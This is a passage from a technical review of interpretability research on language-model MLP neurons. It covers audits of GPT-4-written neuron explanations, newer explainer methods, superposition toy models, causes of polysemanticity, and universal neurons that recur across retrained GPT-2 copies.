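Huang and colleagues use an example to explain how these errors can coexist with scores above 0.8. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the simulation score will drop only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the explanation will get a perfect score.

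The research group EleutherAI describes the same weakness as a bias towards recall. If something fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "fires on 'stop'" is too broad but can still score well. OpenAI's researchers had noticed this kind of problem. Their paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to see that the explanations were overly broad.

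Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a simulation score of 0.95 is no better evidence for an explanation than one of 0.82. The simulation score may still be useful over a wider range, because the audit covered only a narrow band of top scores and included no neurons with scores of 0.1 for comparison.

The explanations are also often vague, and more than 30% of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to". An explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on "mozzarella" or "lasagne". Anyone testing it has to choose an interpretation, and the simulator's predictions also depend on one.

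### Do the explanations identify neurons that matter?

Huang and colleagues used their intervention mode to test whether a neuron carries the concept in its explanation to the model's output. They ran GPT-2 XL on one prompt, recorded the neuron's activation, and then inserted that value while the model processed another prompt.

If a neuron carries the year in the prompts "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is", inserting its value from the first prompt into the run on the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers measured the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changed as expected.

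The researchers used tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. About 27% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have explanations that mention these concepts. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They intervened on the top 1%, then on larger groups, up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also intervened on groups chosen at random or by how closely each neuron's activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

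Choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it still did far worse than choosing them by their activations on the test prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so there were groups of influential neurons that the explanations didn't identify.

Changing a single neuron didn't produce the expected answer in any of the tasks. In the middle and later layers, even changing a whole layer wasn't enough, and only changing several consecutive layers together had an effect.

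A neuron that contributes 2% of the information about a year will fail this demanding standard, because the answer won't change from 2024 to 2001. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its method doesn't cover downstream effects. It gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that a capital letter comes next or might help to count sentences. The audit gives a strong reason not to use these explanations to choose neurons for editing, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about when neurons fire.

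The observational mode also included groups of neurons. The researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to detect whether a text fitted an explanation. They compared neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning with neurons chosen at random:

| F1 score with a probe | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the closest explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
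| Random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations added only 0.04. Information about these concepts seems so widely spread that almost any 16 neurons contain a fair amount of it.

### What better explainers changed

OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revise the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainer models also scored better on average. Later researchers changed how the explainer receives its evidence, trained models specifically for the task, or allowed more than one explanation per neuron.

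Lee and colleagues kept GPT-2 XL and changed only the prompt. OpenAI's format put a number after every token, which made the text hard to read. The simplest replacement gave the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

The new prompt raised the average simulation score from 0.172 to 0.212 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, evidently by helping the weaker model use the evidence. With GPT-4, the average barely changed (0.175 and 0.174). These averages include a group of neurons chosen for their fairly high original scores. On neurons chosen at random, GPT-4 scored about 0.12 with every format, so the new prompt didn't help it explain a typical neuron.

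An explanation can impress careful readers and still predict activations badly. Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's explanations averaged about 4.4, although explanations for neurons selected in the same way had simulation scores of only about 0.23. The raters judged the explanations against a display of the neuron's activations, which is close to a top-text test.

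Choi and colleagues studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They had a small explainer, GPT-4o-mini, write many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They then trained the explainer on these top-scoring descriptions. They also trained their own simulator because prompting a large model for this was too slow.

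On 100 random neurons, the trained explainer's descriptions averaged 0.61. A human expert who could see the scores and revise each description averaged 0.55. Scoring used 20 top-activating texts for every five random ones, so these scores are poor evidence of how well the descriptions fit weak activations. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of the model's 32 layers and then rose again, so the steady decline with depth in GPT-2 XL doesn't occur in every model.

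Two newer methods allow more than one description per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) starts with 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations. A program sorts them into five groups by meaning, and a language model describes each group.

The paper tests a description by having a language model write texts that fit it, and comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary text. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a text of the first kind than on one of the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for GPT-2 XL neurons:

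| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Written by PRISM for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written by PRISM for other neurons, assigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4's single explanation | – | 0.64 |

Some of PRISM's large lead over GPT-4, 0.85 against 0.64, comes from having five attempts. The best of five random descriptions scores 0.65, slightly more than GPT-4's single explanation, and PRISM's average description is no better than GPT-4's. The fairest estimate of what PRISM found is probably the gap between its best descriptions and the best random ones, 0.85 against 0.65, which is still substantial.

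OpenAI had listed neuron L47 N3815 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM produced separate descriptions for it about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For GPT-2 small, the PRISM paper tested only learned features from the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a longer procedure in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o drafts explanations and splits them into separate conditions, and a program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group up to five times, guided by the description's simulation score. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers per model.

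Rewriting raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66, compared with the same procedure without rewriting. This comparison measures the effect of rewriting, not of having several descriptions. The procedure found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models.

These counts are hard to take literally because the number of descriptions depends on how finely a program divides the texts, and PRISM always produces five. For L5 N12085 of Llama, the three descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns with notable institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. The first two are arguably special cases of the third.

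### Why a neuron gets a low score

A low simulation score can come from a poor explanation, a poor simulator or a neuron that no short description fits. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they have to change one part of the procedure while keeping the others fixed.

Researchers can test whether the explainer is at fault by giving the same simulator several descriptions of one neuron. Choi and colleagues show five for neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama. One about capital letters scored 0.28, and one about technical terms scored 0.04. A third, "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. This neuron therefore has a good short description, which an explainer with a single attempt would probably have missed. OpenAI also found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

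Another approach is to test explainers on artificial patterns of activation that each have an intended explanation. OpenAI made 19 of these "neuron puzzles". If an explainer fails on one, neither the simulator nor the neuron can be the cause. But puzzles with neat explanations may be easier than real neurons.

Replacing the simulator while keeping the same descriptions shows how much the simulator affects the scores. Choi and colleagues did this with their 100 neurons. When they used a larger Llama model with OpenAI's style of prompt instead of their trained simulator, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the machine's descriptions and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the expert's. The change of simulator alone therefore lowered both averages by more than 0.2.

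The true value is not necessarily 0.61. As the researchers point out, a trained simulator can learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would recognise, and so give high scores to descriptions that people find unhelpful. Its score is best read as a measure of how well a specialist could predict activations from the description. Both simulators ranked the machine's explanations above the expert's, which is some reassurance about comparisons that use only one simulator.

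It is much harder to establish that a neuron has no short description, because a better one could always turn up. OpenAI suggested that a neuron might lack one because it represents many separate concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. Explainable directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.718 with the same kind of explainer and simulator that gave its neurons 0.147. OpenAI also raised scores by training the subject model with a different activation function, which changes the neurons but not the explainer or simulator. Both results are indirect evidence that the low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves.

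A neuron may also have a short description of a kind that the explainer wasn't set up to find. L11 N2172 of GPT-2 small, whose role may be to make "to" more likely, could be an example. Giving the simulator the description "the next word is probably 'to'" would test this directly.

No one has published results from these later explainers for MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. Cost is probably not the reason. Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 per neuron on writing and scoring descriptions. At that rate, describing and scoring all 24,576 neurons in layers 4 to 11 would cost about $1,100, not counting training a simulator for GPT-2 small.

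## Why one neuron can have many meanings

Many neurons may score badly because no single short description fits them. The leading explanation is superposition, in which features are overlapping directions and each neuron contributes to several of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that this happens in small artificial networks. It's still unclear how much of the mixing in GPT-2 small comes from superposition, because several other mechanisms would produce similar neurons.

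### Three features in two dimensions

The first toy network compresses n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each number in x is one artificially generated feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

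With five features and two dimensions, the network stores more features as they become sparser. When the features are always present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

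For example, three equally important features can have directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the network computes (1, −0.5, −0.5) before the ReLU. The two values of −0.5 are interference from the overlap. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the recovered vector, (1, 0, 0), matches the original exactly.

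When the first two features both equal 1, each reduces the other's output by 0.5, and the network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). When all three equal 1, it outputs only zeros.

The triangle therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. The table compares the triangle, with a bias of zero, to giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third.

| How often each feature is present | Expected squared error, triangle | Expected squared error, two features stored separately |
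|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.395 | 0.098 |

The two options break even when each feature is present about 49% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues found similar switches in trained networks. With two features and one dimension, the less important feature may not be represented, or it may share the dimension by pointing in the opposite direction to the other feature. The best option changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary, which the researchers call a phase change.

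A network that is short of space can leave some features out even when the ones it stores overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which repeats the experiment with equally important features, describes a phase in which this happens.

### From directions to neurons

No nonlinear function acts separately on each of the m numbers in this first network, so they aren't neurons in the sense used for GPT-2 small. Rotating the whole arrangement wouldn't change the output. In an MLP layer, GELU acts on each neuron individually, which creates pressure during training to line features up with neurons.

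Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In one network with ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when the features were present at least half the time. When the features were present at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature had its own pair, each neuron represented four features.

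A larger network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, it contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. The primary feature would cause nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, while the weaker ones would come from a mixture of features. A label for the primary feature would therefore pass the top-text test but could still fail a prediction test.

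The number of possible pairs of neurons grows quickly with the size of the layer. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small form 3,072 × 3,071 / 2 = 4,717,056 pairs. If every pair represented a feature, each neuron would have 3,071 meanings.

This counts possible labels, not features that the layer could use. If ten features are present at once and use 20 different neurons, those neurons form 190 pairs, but only ten of the pairs correspond to features that are present. Elhage and colleagues also apply a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. This result limits the number of recoverable features to a multiple of the number of neurons, though the multiple can be large if the features are very rare.

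Even if there were only ten times as many features as neurons, and each feature involved two neurons, the average neuron would have 20 meanings.

Superposition predicts that neurons become more polysemantic as features become rarer, but we can't tell from this alone whether neurons in layers 4 to 11 should be more or less polysemantic than earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues use rarity to explain why the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose later layers detect rarer things. They also use it to explain their impression that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic. That layer may have to distinguish many rare cases, such as "die" in English and in German.

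Feucht and Bau describe evidence from other language models that fits the second pattern. Early layers contained polysemantic neurons that fired on various rare word sequences, while some neurons in middle layers were monosemantic and responded to a broad context, such as Python code. A firm prediction for GPT-2 small would require measuring how rare the features in each layer are.

### What several meanings do to a simulation score

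Suppose a neuron has k meanings, each present on a fraction p of tokens. No two meanings occur on the same token, and each produces an activation of 1. If an explanation captures one meaning perfectly and misses the rest, the simulated activation is 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere.

The real activations have an average of kp and a variance of kp(1 − kp). The simulated ones have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Both are 1 on a share p of tokens, so their covariance is p − kp² = p(1 − kp). Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

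score = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))]

If the meanings are rare, this is close to 1/√k. A perfect explanation of one meaning would then score about 0.71 for a neuron with two meanings, 0.5 with four and 0.22 with 20.

This is an idealisation, not an estimate for any real neuron, and it can't be used to work out the number of meanings from a score. The average score of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL would correspond to about 44 meanings per neuron, but a vague explanation of a neuron with a single meaning could get the same score.

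The result also changes a lot if some meanings activate the neuron more strongly than others. If meaning i produces an activation of cᵢ, an explanation that captures only the first meaning scores about c₁/√(Σcᵢ²). For example, if one meaning produces an activation of 6 and three others produce 2 each, an explanation of only the strongest scores 6/√48, or 0.87. That score would have put it among OpenAI's best explanations, even though it misses three of the four meanings.

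### Mixing without a shortage of space

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as one of several forms of polysemanticity. Features can also end up in the same neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Because the starting weights are random, some neurons initially respond slightly to two or more features, and training can strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. They found that regularisation (here, a training penalty that favours sparse activations) and random noise in the neurons can both strengthen the overlap in this way.

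The starting weights could cause this even when a layer has more neurons than features. If 1,000 features each started out most strongly connected to a random neuron in a layer of 3,072, about 28% of them would share that neuron with at least one other feature. Training might then separate many of them, especially features that often occur together and so interfere with each other.

On this account, middle and late neurons would combine unrelated features, and a wider layer wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The combinations should also differ between copies of the model trained from different starting points. The prediction from superposition is less clear. In the toy networks, correlations between features strongly affected which ones shared a neuron or direction, so some combinations might recur in every copy. Lecomte and colleagues present their account as compatible with superposition,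 and a real layer could contain both kinds of mixing.

Neurons may also work in groups, so that one neuron's activation is ambiguous without the others. For example, suppose feature A activates neurons 1 and 2, while feature B activates only neuron 1. Neuron 1 is polysemantic even though there are no more features than neurons, but the two neurons together distinguish A from B. If middle and late neurons work like this, single-neuron labels will remain poor, while even fairly arbitrary groups of neurons will carry a lot of information.

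Some evidence for this comes from GPT-2 small. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) trained probes on several groups of its MLP neurons, including a random group. The probes identified the current word with about 85% accuracy for every group. As with the 16 random neurons in the audit of GPT-2 XL, though, successful probes show that the information is present but don't show that later layers use it.

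A third possibility is that different levels of activation in one neuron have different meanings. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations on texts sorted into classes, such as news about business or sport. For each class, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and in the most responsive neurons the distributions for different classes often overlapped little. The researchers assign each class the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that class and τ sets the width.

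In one neuron in a Llama model, a range of activation values corresponded to science and technology. Texts near the middle of that range were about subjects like microprocessors, those near the upper end mixed technology with business, and those near the lower end included sport and world news. If middle- and late-layer neurons in GPT-2 small behave like this, their weak activations have meanings of their own, and a list of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly covers only one end of its scale.

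Haider and colleagues found that the classes began to separate around layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 and moved further apart in later layers. This seems to match the boundary between early and middle layers quite well, but it is weak evidence about GPT-2 small's MLP neurons. The "neurons" in their study are coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers, which can take large negative values, unlike MLP neurons. Their model had also been fine-tuned to classify texts, which could itself separate the classes in later layers.

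### Clustering the reasons a neuron fires

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) is the most direct study of multiple meanings in GPT-2 small's MLP neurons. Foote's method groups a neuron's activating texts by what the neuron responded to in each one. It multiplies each number in the MLP layer's input by the neuron's corresponding input weight and keeps the 768 products separate instead of adding them up. Foote calls this list of products a neuron embedding.

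The made-up neuron with input weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.4) can fire equally strongly for different reasons. The inputs (2.75, 0, 0) and (0, −3, 1) both give a weighted sum of 2.2, so they produce the same activation. Their embeddings, (2.2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.8, 0.4), have no nonzero positions in common, so they show a difference that the activation alone can't.

Foote ran 10,000 examples from OpenWebText through the model. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 examples with an activation of at least 75% of the maximum listed in Neuroscope. He took the first 100 above this threshold instead of the strongest 100, to get more variety. He then measured the distance between each pair of embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and merged nearby examples into clusters until the clusters were more than 0.5 apart.

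A neuron in layer 7 (or layer 6, if Foote counts from 1) had six clusters. Two of these were about numbers of events, so the neuron may have fewer than six meanings. Foote reports that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 small.

Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 times as many examples of the first as of the second. A reader who looked at 20 examples drawn at random in this proportion would have about a 67% chance of seeing none of the rare behaviour, so the neuron would probably appear monosemantic.

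Over all neurons in the model, the median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. The clustering rule guarantees some of this separation because it merges anything closer than 0.5, but clusters based on the MLP layer's input, without the neuron's weights, were less distinct, with median distances of 0.31 within and 0.63 between. Including the weights therefore seems to isolate what each neuron responds to.

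Foote doesn't report the number of clusters by layer, so his results don't show whether late neurons have more meanings than early ones. A count by layer would also depend on the 0.5 threshold and would miss meanings whose activations all stay below 75% of the maximum.

Liu and colleagues give counts by layer, but for models other than GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of meanings per neuron was 5.05 in layer 5, 5.53 in layer 10, 4.70 in layer 20 and 4.48 in layer 31. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, it stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 at every depth they tested. These figures show no increase towards the end of the model, but they cover only texts that activate a neuron strongly.

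### One word with several senses

Some neurons may look polysemantic because a single word has several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about lenders and about rivers could be combining two concepts or just responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 small, using 407 nouns and verbs from sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word.

They compared the activations of a whole MLP layer on pairs of sentences, using cosine similarity. The pairs had the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, different words with the same sense, or different words with different senses. From the average similarity M of each kind of pair, they calculated

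R_lex = [M(same word, different sense) − M(different word, same sense)] / [M(same word, same sense) − M(different word, different sense)]

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The values for GPT-2 small were:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_lex | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

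The word itself matters more than its meaning in every layer. The difference shrinks through the early layers, changes little from layer 4 to layer 10, and shrinks again in layer 11. These values describe the similarity of whole layers, so they don't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word. They required the average activations for the two senses to differ by more than two standard deviations. In every layer, fewer than 1% of neurons met this threshold. Each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences, so some of these neurons probably met it by chance.

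Neurons that respond to one word regardless of its sense explain only part of the apparent polysemanticity. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for these neurons, about 10% of the neurons previously flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged, on average across layers. In layer 6, the share was 6.5%. The correction was deliberately cautious, so the true share could be higher. But the correction couldn't account for a neuron like L11 N2172, whose labels include words as different as "able", "up" and "regard".

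### From toy models to GPT-2 small

In a toy network, the researchers choose the features, so they can read from W exactly how many the network stores and which ones share a neuron. Nobody has a list of the features in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of stored features from the size of the weights in W, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that this estimate was never intended as a general measure of superposition.

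The toy features are also much simpler than the features of language. In most of the experiments they occur independently and equally often, and the network only has to copy them or compute their absolute values. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to occur in real models too, but they are much less sure about the geometric patterns, such as triangles and pentagons.

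Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated some of the experiments with other activation functions, and the conditions for superposition looked quite different. In the 120-degree example, ReLU removes the interference of −0.5, but GELU would only reduce it to about −0.15. A network could compensate by learning different weights and biases, but results for ReLU may not hold for GPT-2 small.

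More recently, researchers have used toy models to study how superposition affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the resulting "interference weights" as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular output.

Mixed responses alone can't show that superposition is the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, argues that to show this, researchers would have to identify features with overlapping directions and recover them from the activations by a stated method. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so they would need to recover more than 3,072 features to show that it stores more features than neurons. Even an accurate list of several labels for each neuron wouldn't be enough, because accidental mixing could produce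 the same list.

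## Neurons that recur when the model is retrained

Nobody has a list of GPT-2 small's features to check its neurons against, but researchers can retrain the model and see which neurons recur. They give each copy a different seed, a number that determines its random starting weights. If the copies all have a neuron that fires on the same tokens, that neuron probably reflects something in the training text rather than an accident of the starting weights.

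Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal and expected them to be monosemantic more often than other neurons. They give two reasons in the journal version of their paper. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features tended to get a neuron of their own. The same features should be important in every copy trained on the same data, so these dedicated neurons should recur.

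The other reason is that a mixture is unlikely to recur by chance. Suppose a neuron combines two unrelated features, and training assigns each feature to a random neuron among the 3,072 in a layer. The same two features then have a 1 in 3,072 chance of sharing a neuron in another copy of the model. For four unrelated features, the chance that all four share a neuron is about 1 in 29 billion. But if correlations between features influence which ones share a neuron, as they did in the toy networks, some mixtures could recur much more often.

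### Comparing five copies

A group at Stanford had trained five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on OpenWebText, each with a different seed. Gurnee and colleagues labelled each model's copies a to e and used a as the reference. They repeated the comparison with Pythia-160M, an EleutherAI model with as many layers and MLP neurons as GPT-2 small, trained on a text collection called the Pile. They ran every model on 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set, in passages of 512 tokens.

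For every neuron i in copy a and every neuron j in another copy, the researchers calculated the correlation ρ(i, j) between the two neurons' activations. They used the simulation score formula, with the second neuron's activations in place of the simulated ones. Two copies of GPT-2 small have about 1.36 billion such pairs. The researchers estimated that storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations at the end.

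With 36,864 candidates in each copy, a neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere even if individual neurons have no special role. The researchers therefore built a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers. This replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, roughly as if someone had rotated the layer's activation space. The excess correlation of neuron i is

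ϱᵢ = (1/4) · Σₘ [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, r)]

where m runs over copies b to e, j over the real neurons in copy m, and r over the random mixtures made from them. A neuron counts as universal if ϱᵢ is above 0.5.

For example, a neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.80, against 0.25 for the best random mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.55 and counts as universal. A neuron with averages of 0.85 and 0.40 has an excess correlation of 0.45 and doesn't count, although its real matches are closer. This could happen if many neurons carry parts of the same signal, because random mixtures would then correlate with it too. The measure therefore gives higher scores to signals that belong to one neuron in each copy.

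### How many neurons recur

| Retrained model | Layers | MLP neurons | Share universal | Number universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

The paper gives both the count and the percentage for GPT-2 medium, but they don't quite agree, since 1,253 is 1.27% of 98,304.

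Gurnee and colleagues found the high figure for GPT-2 small surprising. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but say only more experiments could settle this. Size could explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models but not the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of neurons. Their different training data and ways of representing position could contribute to that second gap. So could dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was used for the GPT-2 copies but not for Pythia.

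In GPT-2 medium, a neuron that recurred in one copy usually recurred about as closely in the others. On average, a neuron's correlation with its closest match was only 0.049 higher in the best-matching copy than in the worst, and for universal neurons the difference was 0.105. The closest matches also tended to be at similar depths, so a neuron's depth is partly reproducible too.

The paper doesn't report how many of GPT-2 small's universal neurons are in each layer. Even if all 1,530 were in layers 4 to 11, they would make up only 6.2% of the 24,576 neurons there. At least 93.8% of the middle and late neurons in that copy are therefore not universal by this measure.

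### What universal neurons respond to

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests based on yes-or-no labels. Some labels came from the token itself, such as whether it was all capitals. Others came from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. The researchers used the share of variance that each label explained to sort the neurons into families:

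| Family | What the neurons fire on | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Letter | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subgroup of the single-token family |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the passage the token is | Mostly layers 0 to 2 |
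| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the model |
| Topic | A subject or setting, such as medical text or places in Japan | No particular layers given |

Most examples come from GPT-2 medium. Its layers 4 to 6 are proportionally about as deep as layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 small, which are early layers. The published examples of position neurons come from the GPT-2 small copy, but they are also concentrated in the early layers. The families with the simplest descriptions therefore provide little evidence about layers 4 to 11.

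Single-token neurons were the most common type. A common word such as "on" can have four tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. Several neurons may fire on the same word but respond differently to these versions. The model already starts with a vector for each token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it uses these neurons to extend the limited information in that vector. They found letter neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

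The first neuron found in the previous-token family fired almost exactly when the preceding token contained a comma. The researchers then reran their tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more neurons in the family. Someone who looked only at the words where the comma neuron fired could easily mistake it for polysemantic, because almost any word can follow a comma.

Topic neurons were the hardest to test because no program can reliably label every topic. The researchers used hand-labelled topics and the part of the Pile that each text came from, and they acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, nearly all universal neurons are easier to describe by the next tokens they make more or less likely. A few neurons instead affect the model's confidence or switch attention heads off.

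Gurnee and colleagues say that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, but they don't report what share of them passed a test, or how non-universal neurons did on the same tests. The second figure would be especially useful, because if non-universal neurons did almost as well, recurrence would be a poor guide to which neurons are interpretable.

### The shape of a neuron's activations

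Universal neurons also differ statistically from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues measured the pre-activation z, the weighted sum plus bias before GELU, and calculated

skew = E[(z − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where E is the average over tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z. Skew is positive if the values extend further above the mean than below it. Kurtosis is large if a few values are extreme. A normal distribution, also called a Gaussian, has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

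The pre-activations of universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, while those of most non-universal neurons had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. Universal neurons' pre-activations were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that activates only when a particular feature is present. These neurons also tended to have large negative biases and large weights. Training penalised large weights, so the neurons were probably useful enough to offset the penalty.

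A sum of many small, independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian, so the second pattern suggests that these neurons respond slightly to many things at once. The pattern can't prove this, as three invented neurons illustrate. Each has random background variation with a standard deviation of 1.

| Invented neuron | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One feature on 1 in 1,000 tokens, adding 10 | 0.86 | 11.2 |
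| 100 features, each on 5% of tokens, half adding 1 and half subtracting 1 | 0 | 3.10 |
| One feature on 1 in 100,000 tokens, adding 10 | 0.01 | 3.10 |

The last neuron is monosemantic. Its feature would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million tokens, so its twenty top-activating texts would make its meaning obvious. But its skew and kurtosis are almost the same as those of the neuron with 100 features, because its feature is too rare to affect either average much. A neuron that tracks something gradual, such as how formal a text is, could also have a single meaning and Gaussian pre-activations.

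High skew does not prove that a neuron has a single meaning either. The first neuron would have the same distribution if it responded instead to five unrelated features, each on 1 in 5,000 tokens and never two at once.

### When universal neurons appear during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five retrained copies of GPT-2 small through training. They had versions saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and ran each on 5 million tokens from the Pile. They also tried thresholds other than 0.5. The table gives the share of neurons whose excess correlation was above each threshold:

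| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual threshold, the share of neurons that were universal after 100,000 steps was 83% of the share after 300,000, and most of the later growth came before 200,000. Most universal neurons therefore appeared in the first quarter of training, but the study has no versions of the model from before step 100,000 to show when in that quarter they appeared.

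The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found. Nandan and colleagues used a twentieth of the text and stopped before the end of training. They also compared copy a with each of the four other copies separately, then averaged the four percentages. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over all four copies before applying the threshold.

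They then calculated persistence, the share of universal neurons at one point in training that are still universal at a later one. It was above 80% overall, above 90% in layers 10 and 11, and lowest in layers 2 to 5, which include the first two middle layers. If universal status were assigned at random each time, persistence would be about 6%.

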